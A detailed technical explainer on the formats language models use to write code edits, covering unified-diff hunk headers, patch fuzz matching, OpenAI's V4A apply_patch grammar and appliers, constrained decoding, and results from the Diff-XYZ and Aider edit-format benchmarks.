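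In the header, `-5,7` means the hunk starts at line 5 of the old file and covers seven lines, and `+5,7` means the same for the new file. Each count is the six context lines plus one changed line. If the edit also added a one-line comment above `total = 0.0`, the header would have to be `@@ -5,7 +5,8 @@`.

The rules for line ranges in hunk headers have some odd exceptions. Diff omits a count of 1 along with its comma, and if a range contains no lines, its starting number is one lower than a reader would expect. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, found no satisfactory specification, so he worked out the rules by experiment for a post on Artima (2006).

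### How the patch program finds the place

According to GNU's *patch Find Inexact Matches*, patch first looks for a hunk's old lines at the line number in the header, adjusted by how far the previous hunk had to move. If they aren't there, it scans forward and backward for them. If a colleague has added two lines at the top of `cart.py` since the model read it, the header is off by two, but patch still finds `weight()` and reports the offset.

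If the hunk doesn't match anywhere in full, patch starts to ignore context, up to a limit set by the fuzz factor. At 1, patch can ignore the first and last lines of context, and at 2, the default, the first two and last two. In the example, the default leaves `def weight(items):`, `total = 0` and `for i in items:`, which still identify the right function. At 3, patch can ignore all the context in an ordinary diff, according to Arch Linux's *PATCH(1)*. Then only `total = 0` has to match, and in a file with many such lines, the header's line number determines which one patch changes. Lenient matching of this kind caused the misplaced edits in Davineni's test on configuration files.

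GNU `patch` is guaranteed to produce a correct result only if the file is an exact copy of the one the diff was made from. The `git apply` command is stricter than `patch` and by default requires every line of context to match, according to Git's documentation.

### Writing the numbers before the code

A diff program compares two finished files, so it can count the lines before it prints the header. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce `-5,7 +5,7` before the rest of the hunk. To get the numbers right, it has to predict how much context it will include and how many lines the new code will take. The new starting line number also depends on earlier hunks. If an earlier hunk adds two lines at the top of `cart.py`, the header for `weight()` becomes `@@ -5,7 +7,7 @@`.

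Sanger adds that some models process a number such as 123 as a single token, so they have to get the line number right in one step, often at the very start of the diff.

A wrong starting line often does no harm, because patch searches for the old code. A wrong count can be worse, because the applier uses the counts to find the end of the hunk. If the header lists eight old lines and the hunk has seven, the applier tries to read the next line as the eighth, and that line may be the header of another hunk. It may then reject the whole patch as corrupt, even if every line of code in it is right.

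Schindelin (2008), in *Allow git-apply to fix up the line counts*, proposed the `--recount` option because many programmers also fail to update the header correctly when they edit a diff by hand. The option makes Git ignore the stated counts and work them out from the hunk. A separate tool, documented in Debian's *RECOUNTDIFF(1)*, corrects the counts and then the starting lines, but it can't tell if someone has deleted the first context line. A harness can therefore easily fix a model's arithmetic, but it can't restore code that the model has left out.

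### Does familiarity help?

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* recommends unified diffs partly because git prints them by default, so models have seen many examples in training. Sanger objected that models have seen far more complete files than diffs. Both are probably right, but a model that knows the format still has to work out the line numbers, which are different for every change.

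Models can learn to write accurate line numbers, at least for short files. In *Diff Models* (2023), CarperAI trained three models on unified diffs from GitHub and noticed that the larger ones got the line numbers right. It reported no accuracy figure, and each training sample had to fit into 2,048 tokens.

*To Diff or Not to Diff* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2026) measured the effect of the numbers by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on different formats. The scores are averages over five sets of Python tasks.

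| Format used in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with numbered lines in the prompt | 37.7% |
| Hunks located by their text | 54.4% |
| Whole functions located by their text | 57.3% |

Numbering the lines in the prompt helped only a little, so miscounting can't be the whole problem. But the applier for the numbered diffs placed edits by line number without checking the context. It applied nearly every edit, and a code checker then found extensive damage. The real patch program would have used the context to correct some of those errors, so the 21-point gap overstates how much line numbers would hurt with a normal applier.

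*SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains open models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, avoids unified diffs for this reason and uses search-and-replace instead. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests a programmer's next edit in a format that keeps the line numbers but omits the line counts of a unified diff. The model writes a file path, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. The prompt shows numbered lines, and every edit must delete at least one line, so the model inserts code by deleting a neighboring line and writing it back with the addition. This rule reduced off-by-one errors in preliminary experiments.

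In a live test, the first version of this system used 59% fewer output tokens than the one it replaced, with no significant drop in accepted suggestions. Line numbers can therefore work in a product if one developer controls the training, the prompt and the applier.

### Aider's version without line numbers

Aider has the model leave the numbers out, so a hunk for `cart.py` can be as short as this:

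```diff
@@ ... @@
 def weight(items):
-    total = 0
+    total = 0.0
```

The applier treats the hunk as a search-and-replace edit. It takes the lines that start with a space or a minus sign as the text to find, and the lines that start with a space or a plus sign as the replacement. In this example, the old and new text are the same as in the `str_replace` call shown earlier. The model doesn't have to count anything, but the text it quotes still has to be accurate and unique.

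Aider also asks for "high-level edits", in which the model replaces a whole function instead of individual lines. For `weight()`, the model would write all five old lines with minus signs, then all five new ones with plus signs. This takes more tokens, but the model can write each version as one coherent piece of code, and a longer quotation is less likely to match the wrong place. The result from Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this, since whole functions scored about three points higher than ordinary hunks located by their text.

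Models still make mistakes in this format. They skip comments and blank lines, remove the indentation that all the lines share, forget plus signs, or jump to another part of the file without starting a new hunk. If a hunk doesn't apply, Aider tries several repairs, alone and in combination:

| Repair | How it works |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the hunk | Aider extracts the old and new versions and computes a fresh diff between them. |
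| Find missing plus signs | It compares the supposedly old lines with the file to discover which ones are really additions. |
| Adjust the indentation | It matches lines whose indentation is off by a uniform amount. |
| Split the hunk | It breaks a large hunk into smaller, overlapping ones and applies each separately. |
| Vary the context | It tries different amounts of the surrounding code to locate the edit. |

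Suppose the model adds the comment `# in grams` to `weight()` but marks it with a space instead of a plus sign. The applier looks for a comment that isn't in the file, so the match fails. Aider can detect that the comment is new by comparing the hunk with the file, and then add it.

Using less context carries the same risk of a wrong match as a high fuzz factor in patch.

### Diff-XYZ: testing formats in isolation

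In a full coding task, a model can fail because it misunderstood the problem, and its edit format may have nothing to do with it. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, removed that complication. They treated a diff as the new code minus the old code and gave the model two of the three, which produces three tasks:

- **Apply:** given the old code and the diff, write the new code.
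- **Reverse:** given the new code and the diff, write the old code.
- **Generate:** given the old and new code, write the diff.

The benchmark contains 1,000 changes from open-source projects, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Each change affects one file of roughly 40 to 1,000 lines, and about half have more than one hunk. Because different diffs can describe the same change, a program applies each generated diff to the old code and checks whether the result matches the new code, ignoring blank lines.

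Glukhov and colleagues compared four formats. Besides search-and-replace and the standard unified diff, they tried one with the relaxed header `@@ ... @@`, and one that replaces the plus sign, minus sign and space with the words ADD, DEL and CON. Every prompt described the format and gave an example. These are the shares of generated diffs that produced exactly the right file:

| Model | Unified diff | Relaxed header | Word markers | Search-and-replace |
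|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 6% | 6% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | 3% | 4% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 83% | 66% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 36% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 1% | 2% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 6% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
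| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23% | 17% | 1% | 68% |

Search-and-replace was clearly the best format for the larger models. The small Qwen models did badly in every format, and the 7B model got only 28% right in its best one. Search-and-replace was still the best format for every Qwen model that got anything right. The one small model that did better with a diff, GPT-4.1 nano, needed a standard unified diff rather than a modified one. The paper's table therefore contradicts its introduction, which states that modified unified diffs work best for smaller models.

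With the relaxed header, which omits the numbers, GPT-4.1 fell from 77% to 6%, while Claude and Gemini did slightly better. GPT-4.1's drop is surprising because the applier used the numbers only to choose between several matches, which was necessary in less than 1% of cases. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help models keep hunks in order, and that models have seen few diffs without them. Neither idea explains why only some models did worse. Differences in training might, but the benchmark can't test that.

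In a separate test where the prompt asked for a unified diff without describing the format, GPT-4.1 gave more than half of its answers in V4A, another diff format without line numbers, which OpenAI had trained it to write. Describing the format in the prompt raised its share of correct results from 34% to 76%.

In the same test, 98% of GPT-4o's diffs were readable when it was given the description, but only 55% applied and 33% produced the right file. Most of the failures were therefore diffs that didn't match the file, but more than a fifth of all its diffs applied without an error and produced the wrong code.

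Most models were better at reading diffs than at writing them. The next table gives the share of exactly correct files in the other two tasks.

| Model | Apply: unified diff | Apply: search-and-replace | Reverse: unified diff | Reverse: search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 57% | 85% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 57% | 81% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 37% | 33% | 2% | 1% |
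| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 97% | 82% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | 34% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 16% | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 38% | 41% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 58% | 75% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84% | 92% | 87% | 85% |

The GPT models' results support Glukhov and colleagues' conclusion that search-and-replace is good for writing changes but poor for reading them. Claude, Gemini and most of the Qwen models, however, applied search-and-replace edits more accurately than unified diffs. Three GPT models of different strength all scored 57%, which looks more like a shared quirk in how they handled the prompt than a limit on their ability.

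In the generation task, the model sees the finished code, so the benchmark tests only whether it can write a known change in a given format, not whether it can work out what to change. The benchmark also largely removes the line-number problem, so the scores for standard unified diffs are probably higher than they would be with a strict applier. In Davineni's test, a strict applier rejected almost all of Claude Sonnet 5's diffs, even though that model is newer than any in the table.

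The models also had no tools, no step-by-step reasoning and only one attempt. A model in a coding agent can reason about the hunk before writing the header and retry after an error, so these scores don't measure how often a working product would fail.

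## OpenAI's apply_patch format

OpenAI's apply_patch tool takes patches in V4A, a diff format without line numbers. For the `cart.py` task, a patch can be as short as this:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: cart.py
@@ def weight(items):
-    total = 0
+    total = 0.0
*** End Patch
```

Minus signs, plus signs and context lines work as they do in a unified diff. The model writes a line copied from the file after `@@`, where a unified diff has line numbers. This is usually the first line of a class or function, and the applier looks below it for the lines to change.

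OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide specifies three lines of context above and below each change. If those lines don't uniquely identify the location, the patch also needs an `@@` line naming the class or function that contains the change.

### Operations and grammar

One patch can change several files. This is a condensed version of the grammar in OpenAI's *Model guidance*, with line breaks left out:

```
patch   = "*** Begin Patch"  section...  "*** End Patch"
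section = add | delete | update
add     = "*** Add File: " path, then ("+" text)...
delete  = "*** Delete File: " path
update  = "*** Update File: " path, ["*** Move to: " path], [changes]
changes = (anchor | line)..., ["*** End of File"]
anchor  = "@@"  |  "@@ " text
line    = " " text  |  "-" text  |  "+" text
```

Three dots mean "one or more", a vertical bar means "or", and square brackets mark optional parts. Every line of a new file needs a plus sign, and a deletion has only a header. To rename a file, the model writes an update with a `*** Move to:` line, with or without other changes. A bare `@@` starts a new hunk without naming a place, and `*** End of File` means the text just before it is at the end of the file.

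The grammar accepts any text as a path. The GPT-4.1 guide tells models never to use absolute paths, but its applier doesn't check for them, and the sample output in *Model guidance* uses one, `/app/page.tsx`.

The grammar also allows patches that the applier rejects. For code that repeats many times, OpenAI's guide suggests two `@@` lines in a row, the first naming a class and the second a method. The applier printed further down the same page requires changes directly after the first `@@` line, so the guide's example patch fails with the error "Nothing in this section".

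*The V4A Diff Format* (2026) reports that Warp, which makes a terminal with a built-in coding agent, found a similar problem in Codex. Warp says Codex mishandles file sections with more than one `@@` line. Codex's tests include a patch with two separate hunks that applies correctly, so the problem probably occurs when one `@@` line directly follows another.

### How the reference applier finds the place

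The applier in the guide is a Python program that OpenAI also used in training. It handles each hunk in three steps:

1. If the `@@` line names a place, the applier looks for a line with exactly that text, then for one that differs only in surrounding spaces. It moves to the line below.
2. It joins the context lines and minus lines into one passage and searches for it from there to the end of the file. It tries an exact match first, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, then ignores all surrounding spaces, including indentation.
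3. It takes the first match, records the change, and starts the next hunk's search after that passage.

The applier keeps a "fuzz" score of how loosely the patch matched:

| Match | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0 |
| Ignoring spaces at the ends of lines | 1 |
| Ignoring all surrounding spaces | 100 |
| Text marked as end of file turns up elsewhere | 10,000 more |

The top-level function discards this score, so a patch that scores 10,100 gets the same "Done!" as a perfect one. A developer could easily make the code reject patches that score above some limit.

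The score would reveal a bug in the applier. When Python splits a file into lines, it leaves an empty string after the final line break, so the applier looks for end-of-file text one line too low. Suppose a patch has a bare `@@` and marks `return total` as the end of `cart.py`. The applier misses the intended match on line 11, searches again from the top, and changes the identical line 5 in `subtotal()`, giving that match a score of 10,000.

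The applier works out all the new files before it writes any, so one failed match leaves every file untouched. It then prints an error but exits with a success code, so a harness that checks only the exit code will count the failed patch as applied.

The line `*** Add File: cart.py` can also overwrite an entire existing file without an error. The applier has a check that should stop a patch from adding a file that already exists, but it covers only files that the same patch also updates or deletes. Codex's applier also overwrites existing files, but the sample code in OpenAI's *Apply Patch* documentation creates new files in a mode that fails if the file exists.

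### Two patches for `cart.py`

With `@@ def weight(items):`, the applier finds line 7, starts searching at line 8, and changes the correct `total = 0`. It compares whole lines, so, unlike Anthropic's sample applier, it returns an error if the harness runs the same patch twice.

Now suppose that the model leaves out the function name:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: cart.py
@@
-    total = 0
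+    total = 0.0
*** End Patch
```

This patch is valid under the grammar, although it doesn't follow the instruction to include context. The applier starts at the top, finds `total = 0` on line 2, and edits `subtotal()`. It never checks for a second match. The fuzz score is 0 because the text matched exactly.

Naming the function doesn't always prevent this. If a colleague has renamed `weight()` to `total_grams()` since the model read the file, the applier can't find `def weight(items):`. It then ignores the `@@` line, searches from the top, and edits `subtotal()`, again with a score of 0.

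The same happens if the model copies only part of the line, such as `@@ def weight`. The guide's own example, `@@ class BaseClass`, is also incomplete because it omits the colon that a Python class line needs. In both cases, the applier can find the right place only by using the context lines.

Too much context can also make a patch fail. The three lines above the change include `def weight(items):`. If the model names that line after `@@` and then repeats it as context, the applier looks for it below line 7 and doesn't find it. So for a change near the top of a function, the model has to leave out some of the context the guide asks for.

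Hunks have to follow the order of the file, too. Suppose a patch's first hunk changes line 8, in `weight()`, and its second, headed `@@ def subtotal(items):`, is meant to change `return total` in `subtotal()`. The applier has already passed `subtotal()`, so it ignores the header, keeps searching downward, and changes the `return total` in `weight()` instead.

### When the indentation is wrong

OpenAI's sample code in *Model guidance* prompts a model to add a Cancel button to a web page. The line `return (` has no indentation in the file, but the model quotes it with the conventional two spaces. An applier that required an exact match would reject this patch. The GPT-4.1 applier ignores indentation when matching, so it accepts the patch and inserts the new button indented six spaces, next to a button indented four.

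That does no harm in JavaScript, but it can break Python. Suppose the model writes the `weight()` patch with two spaces of indentation instead of four. The applier finds line 8 by ignoring the difference, then inserts the new line exactly as the model wrote it:

```python
def weight(items):
  total = 0.0
    for i in items:
        total += i.grams
    return total
```

Python can't run this file, but the applier discards the score of 100 and reports success. Zed's applier would have added the two missing spaces.

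### What Codex does now

Codex now uses an applier written in Rust. *File Editing Engines Audit* (SamSaffron, 2026) describes its four matching passes. The first three are the same as in the GPT-4.1 applier, and the fourth treats curly quotation marks, long dashes and unusual spaces as their plain equivalents. Codex locates all the hunks first, then applies them from the bottom of the file up so that inserted lines don't shift the positions of the remaining hunks.

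| Patch | GPT-4.1 applier | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bare `@@`, text occurs twice | Changes the first match | Changes the first match |
| Text after `@@` is missing from the file | Ignores the `@@` line | Returns an error |
| Wrong indentation | Inserts the new lines as written | Inserts the new lines as written |
| Only plus lines below a named `@@` line | Inserts them below that line | Adds them at the end of the file |
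| Long dash in the file, hyphen in the patch | Returns an error | Accepts the match |

The patch with the bare `@@` therefore still edits `subtotal()` in Codex. The renamed function no longer causes damage, because Codex stops when it can't find `def weight(items):`. *The V4A Diff Format* says that Codex rejects a patch if it mismatches tabs and spaces, but Codex's code ignores such differences.

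Codex handles insertions worse than the older applier does. Suppose the model wants `weight()` to return early when the cart is empty:

```
@@ def weight(items):
+    if not items:
+        return 0.0
```

The GPT-4.1 applier puts the two new lines at the top of the function. Codex finds `def weight(items):` but adds the lines at the end of the file, after `return total`, where they never run. The file is still valid Python. The model can avoid this by including at least one context line or minus line, which gives Codex a position for the insertion.

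Codex also replaces the whole matched passage, including the context lines, with the text from the patch. If an unchanged comment contains a long dash and the model types a hyphen instead, Codex accepts the match and writes the hyphen into the file. The GPT-4.1 applier leaves context lines as they were in the file.

### JSON, free text and JavaScript

A model can send the same patch in several ways. The GPT-4.1 guide defines a tool with one JSON field, `input`, which contains the entire patch:

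```json
{"input": "*** Begin Patch\n*** Update File: cart.py\n@@ def weight(items):\n-    total = 0\n+    total = 0.0\n*** End Patch"}
```

The guide also has the model wrap the patch in a shell command, which this example omits. The applier accepts only text that starts with `*** Begin Patch`, so the harness has to run the command or remove the wrapper. According to SamSaffron, Codex can extract a patch from a shell command because GPT models tend to write patches that way.

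As in a `str_replace` call, the model has to escape code inside JSON, so the Python line `print("Done\n")` becomes `print(\"Done\\n\")`. If the model doesn't double the backslash, the harness reads a real line break in the middle of the line. The rest of the line then starts with a quotation mark instead of a space, plus or minus, so the applier rejects the patch as malformed. In a search-and-replace edit, the same mistake in the new text would insert the line break into the file without raising an error.

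With a free-text tool, the harness takes the model's output as is, so the model doesn't have to escape anything. OpenAI introduced such tools with GPT-5. In August 2025, the Codex change *freeform apply_patch tool (#2576)* made free text the default for GPT-5. Codex kept the JSON version for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, because they could call only ordinary JSON tools.

Codex dropped the JSON version in May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Deletes Function-Style apply_patch* (2026). The OpenAI engineer who removed it said the tool was harder to reason about with two ways to call it. The article adds that recent models write patches more naturally as free text, but gives no measurements.

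OpenAI's API also has a built-in apply_patch tool. Each call contains one operation, with separate fields for its type (create, update or delete), the file's path and the diff. The diff contains only `@@` lines and code, because the fields replace the begin and end markers and the file headers. The documentation lists no move operation. Changing five files takes five operations, and OpenAI leaves developers to decide whether a failure in one should undo the others.

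Codex can also have the model call tools by writing a short JavaScript program. The documentation for *hpatch*, a third-party program that gives Codex a more compact editing language, shows an apply_patch call in this mode. The patch sits between backticks inside the program, so the model again has to escape some characters. JavaScript turns `\n` between backticks into a line break, and an unescaped backtick in the code ends the patch early.

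### Constrained decoding

A free-text tool can also come with a grammar. OpenAI's sample code passes the V4A grammar along with the tool, so that the model can write only text that fits it. This is constrained decoding, and it repeats the same steps for each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid patch.
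3. The checker sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
4. The system picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

Suppose the model has just written `*** Begin Patch` and a line break. It gives `***` a probability of 70% and `---`, which would start a unified diff, 30%. No valid patch continues with `---`, so the checker removes it and the probability of `***` rises to 100%.

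The model assigns a probability of 76% to `Update` as the next word, 19% to `Add` and 5% to `End`. A patch needs at least one file section, so the checker removes `End`, which leaves `Update` with 80% and `Add` with 20%. The model can stop only after writing `*** End Patch`.

The grammar prevents most malformed patches. It also prevents a less obvious mistake, in which the model leaves an empty line before `*** End Patch` for readability. The GPT-4.1 applier treats that line as context, looks for an empty line after `total = 0`, and finds none. The grammar rules out the empty line because it requires every line of a change to start with a space, plus or minus.

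A JSON tool's schema can guarantee that the call has an `input` field containing text, but not that the text is a valid patch. With either kind of tool, if the model reaches its output limit halfway through a patch, the end marker is missing and the applier rejects the patch. A whole-file rewrite has no such marker for the harness to check, so a truncated file could be saved.

The grammar can't guarantee that a patch matches the file, because the checker never reads the file. The grammar accepts any text between a minus sign and the end of the line, so `-    total = 1` is as valid as `-    total = 0`, even though `cart.py` contains no `total = 1`. The *hpatch* documentation notes that an edit that is valid under its own grammar can still fail because a file is missing or the target is ambiguous.

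The sample diff in the *Apply Patch* documentation accidentally misquotes its sample file. The file has the line `return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)`, but the diff has `return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)`. The misquoted line fits the grammar, but neither the GPT-4.1 applier nor Codex would find it in the file, because both ignore spaces only at the start and end of a line.

A model can carry over syntax from another format without breaking the grammar. For example, the grammar accepts the unified-diff header `@@ -5,7 +5,7 @@` because any text may follow `@@` and a space. The GPT-4.1 applier looks for a line that reads `-5,7 +5,7 @@`, finds none, and ignores the header, so the patch can still succeed if its context matches the file, but Codex rejects the patch.

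## What Aider's benchmarks measured

Paul Gauthier, the developer of Aider, has published benchmark results on edit formats since July 2023. Every test asks a model to change code and write the change in a given format. A low score can therefore mean that the model wrote the wrong code, or that it wrote the right code in a form Aider couldn't apply.

### Four formats on 133 exercises

Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* describes the original test, which uses 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a website for practicing programming. Each exercise has instructions, a file of empty functions to fill in, and unit tests that the model never sees. If the tests fail, Aider sends the model the first 50 lines of the error output and gives it a second attempt.

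Gauthier ran several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two ways of expressing a change and two ways of sending it:

| | Plain text in the reply | Function call |
|---|---|---|
| The complete new file | "whole" | "whole-func" |
| Old lines, then new lines | "diff" | "diff-func" |

Function calls, OpenAI's early form of tool calls, put the code inside JSON and did worse than plain whole files for every model. Whole files were the most reliable choice overall, although GPT-4 did about as well with search-and-replace edits. Gauthier kept whole files for GPT-3.5 and search-and-replace for GPT-4, because GPT-4 was slow and expensive when it had to retype a file.

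GPT-3.5 often misused the search-and-replace format by quoting the entire old file and then writing the entire new one, which takes twice the output of a rewrite. When making function calls, it often called `python`, a function Aider had not offered, and put a whole Python program where the arguments belonged. Gauthier suspected that this came from OpenAI's fine-tuning for ChatGPT's code interpreter, a feature that runs Python, but had no way to check. If so, it is an early case of a model using a tool from its training instead of the one it was given.

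Gauthier ran most combinations of model and format only once. OpenAI's models gave varying answers to identical requests, so he repeated one GPT-3.5 test ten times and found little change in the total score. Prompt wording made more difference. According to Aider's *Release history*, better prompts in version 0.18.0 raised the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 64% to 71%.

### Refactoring with unified diffs

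The Exercism files are short, and GPT-4 Turbo replaced code with placeholder comments in only two or three of the exercises. In December 2023, Gauthier built a test to make this happen more often. A script searched nine popular Python projects for long methods inside even longer classes, and found 89 that a programmer could move out of their class without rewriting them. The model had to turn each one into a standalone function and update the calls to it.

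A program checked that the file was still valid Python, that the new function was about as large as the old method, and that the class had shrunk by about the same amount. It did not run the code, so a model could pass with a small copying error. These are the scores that Aider reported:

| Model | Search-and-replace | Unified diff without line numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 26% | 59% |

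The older GPT-4 could not have scored above 72%, because 28% of the files were too long for it to read. With unified diffs, it solved about four-fifths of the tasks whose files it could read.

The drop in placeholder comments explains only a small part of the gain, although Aider presents the result as a cure for laziness. GPT-4 Turbo left these comments in 12 tasks with search-and-replace and 4 with unified diffs, while the score rose by about 36 tasks. Edits that failed to apply may explain much of the rest. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which has later results from the same test, lists an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed the search-and-replace format in only 6.8% of tasks.

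The new format also came with its own prompt and applier. Gauthier measured their effects by removing one feature at a time:

| Feature removed | Effect on editing errors |
|---|---|
| The instruction to replace whole functions instead of single lines | 30–50% more errors |
| The applier's repairs to imperfect diffs | 9 times as many errors, on the Exercism exercises |

These figures count edits that failed to apply or produced invalid code, and Aider doesn't report the original number of errors. But if the applier alone can change the error count ninefold, the format can't be the only cause of the jump from 20% to 61%.

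The benefit was smaller in later runs. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.1% with unified diffs and 21.4% with search-and-replace. The leaderboard lists the original GPT-4 Turbo at 50.6% with unified diffs, ten points below the announced result, with no explanation for the difference.

Gauthier also tried a popular remedy for laziness, telling the model in the prompt that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. This lowered the scores in both formats.

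### The same code in plain text and in JSON

By August 2024, OpenAI had added a strict mode that forces a model's JSON to fit a given schema. Gauthier wanted to know whether function calls now worked as well as plain text. Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024) describes a test in which four models wrote complete files for the 133 Python exercises, either as plain text or in the `content` field of a function call. Each model had one attempt per exercise, and Gauthier averaged the results of five runs.

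Willison (2024), in a post also titled *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, gives these averages from Aider's chart:

| Model | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60.8% with plain text and clearly less with JSON. Strict mode didn't help, because the models could already write valid JSON and the errors were in the code inside it. In one case, GPT-4o put "There'll" in a Python string with single quotation marks. Python needs a backslash before that apostrophe, and JSON needs a second backslash to preserve the first. The code arrived with no backslash, so Python ended the string after "There".

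Escaping can't fully explain the lower scores with JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no syntax errors in either version of the test, but it scored 6.4 points lower with JSON, a loss of eight to nine exercises per run. Gauthier concluded that the extra formatting may distract a model from the programming problem.

This is one of Aider's cleaner comparisons because the model writes a whole file in both cases and only the wrapper changes. It shows that a tool's schema can lower the quality of the code even when every call is valid. But all four models date from 2024, and the penalty may be quite different for newer models with much more training in tool use.

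### The polyglot benchmark

By late 2024, the best models solved 112 of the 133 Python exercises, and each new record beat the last by only one or two exercises. Aider (2024) introduced a harder replacement. Seven models attempted all 697 Exercism problems in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. All seven solved the same 258, which Gauthier discarded as far too easy. The new benchmark consists of the 225 problems that at most three models solved.

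Gauthier wanted the top models of the time to score between about 5% and 50% on the new benchmark. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 88.0%, which leaves a smaller percentage to gain than the old benchmark had when Gauthier replaced it.

A model still gets two attempts, and the system prompt tells it which edit format to use, as Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains. Besides the share of exercises solved, the leaderboard has a column for "correct edit format", which Aider's *Benchmark notes* defines as the share of exercises in which the model kept to its format. One malformed response is enough to fail an exercise on this measure:

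```
well-formed rate = 1 - (exercises with a malformed response / all exercises)
GPT-5, high effort = 1 - (19 / 225) = 91.6%
```

Aider's code also counts a response as malformed if its search text doesn't match the file, so the column combines malformed edits with failed matches. The column doesn't count lossy edits, which show up only if they make a test fail.

A model can still solve a task after a malformed response, because Aider reports the error and asks for a corrected edit. On the refactoring leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed its edit format in only 7.9% of tasks but solved 49.4%, so it must have recovered from a malformed response in at least 41.5% of tasks.

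The rate is also measured per exercise, not per edit. GPT-5 at high effort solved 117 exercises on its first attempt and needed a second for the other 108, so it wrote at least 333 responses. Of these, 22 were malformed, or at most 6.6%.

Aider's leaderboard includes these results from 2025:

| Model | Solved | Exercises with a malformed response | Well-formed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 88.0% | 19 | 91.6% |
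| GPT-5, medium effort | 86.7% | 26 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 81.3% | 30 | 86.7% |
| o3-pro, high effort | 84.9% | 5 | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 83.1% | 1 | 99.6% |
| Grok 4, high effort | 79.6% | 6 | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning | 74.2% | 6 | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 72.0% | 6 | 97.3% |

All of them wrote search-and-replace edits, Gemini in the "diff-fenced" variant.

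The newest run on the leaderboard is from October 3, 2025, and Gauthier last updated the page that November. Aider's release history lists support for GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, but the leaderboard has no results for either, so the benchmark provides no evidence about more recent models.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what a coding agent does. Aider puts the files into the prompt and reads the edits from the model's plain-text reply, so the model can't invent or omit a tool-call field. The files don't change between reading and editing, so anchors can't go stale. Most exercises start from a file of empty functions, so a bad edit has little working code to damage. An agent that makes 50 tool calls in a large project has many more chances to make a mistake.

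### A default format for each model

The leaderboard usually shows a model in only one format, the one that Gauthier considers best for it. Aider's choices go back to the first benchmark:

| Model | Default format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Whole file | It couldn't use diffs reliably |
| GPT-4 | Search-and-replace | As good as whole files, but faster and cheaper |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unified diff without line numbers | Fewer placeholder comments |
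| Claude 3 Opus | Search-and-replace | Its best format |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Whole file | The only format it used reliably |
| Gemini models | Search-and-replace, path inside the fence | They often got the usual fence wrong |
| GPT-5 | Search-and-replace | None given |
| Lesser-known models | Whole file | The easiest format |

The same developer released both Claude 3 models in March 2024. Aider (2024) reported that Opus solved 68.4% of the Python exercises and Sonnet 54.9%. Opus's greater general ability probably explains why only it could handle search-and-replace. Weaker general ability may also explain why other models do badly in a format, whatever tools their developers used in training.

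Because of these defaults, the leaderboard probably understates how much a poorly matched format can hurt a model's results. A few models appear in two formats, mostly on Aider's *Code editing leaderboard*, which covers the 133 Python exercises. The Qwen results come from the polyglot benchmark.

| Model | Format | Solved | Well-formed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | Whole file | 80.5% | 100% |
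| | Search-and-replace | 69.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | Whole file | 70.7% | 90.0% |
| | Search-and-replace | 61.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Whole file | 66.2% | 100% |
| | Search-and-replace | 63.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | Unified diff | 63.9% | 97.0% |
| | Search-and-replace | 57.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Whole file | 16.4% | 99.6% |
| | Search-and-replace | 8.0% | 71.6% |

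All five models solved fewer exercises with search-and-replace. For Gemini, Llama and Qwen, malformed edits may be part of the reason. But o1-mini and GPT-4 Turbo followed the search-and-replace format perfectly and still solved fewer exercises with it, so a high well-formed rate doesn't mean a format suits a model.

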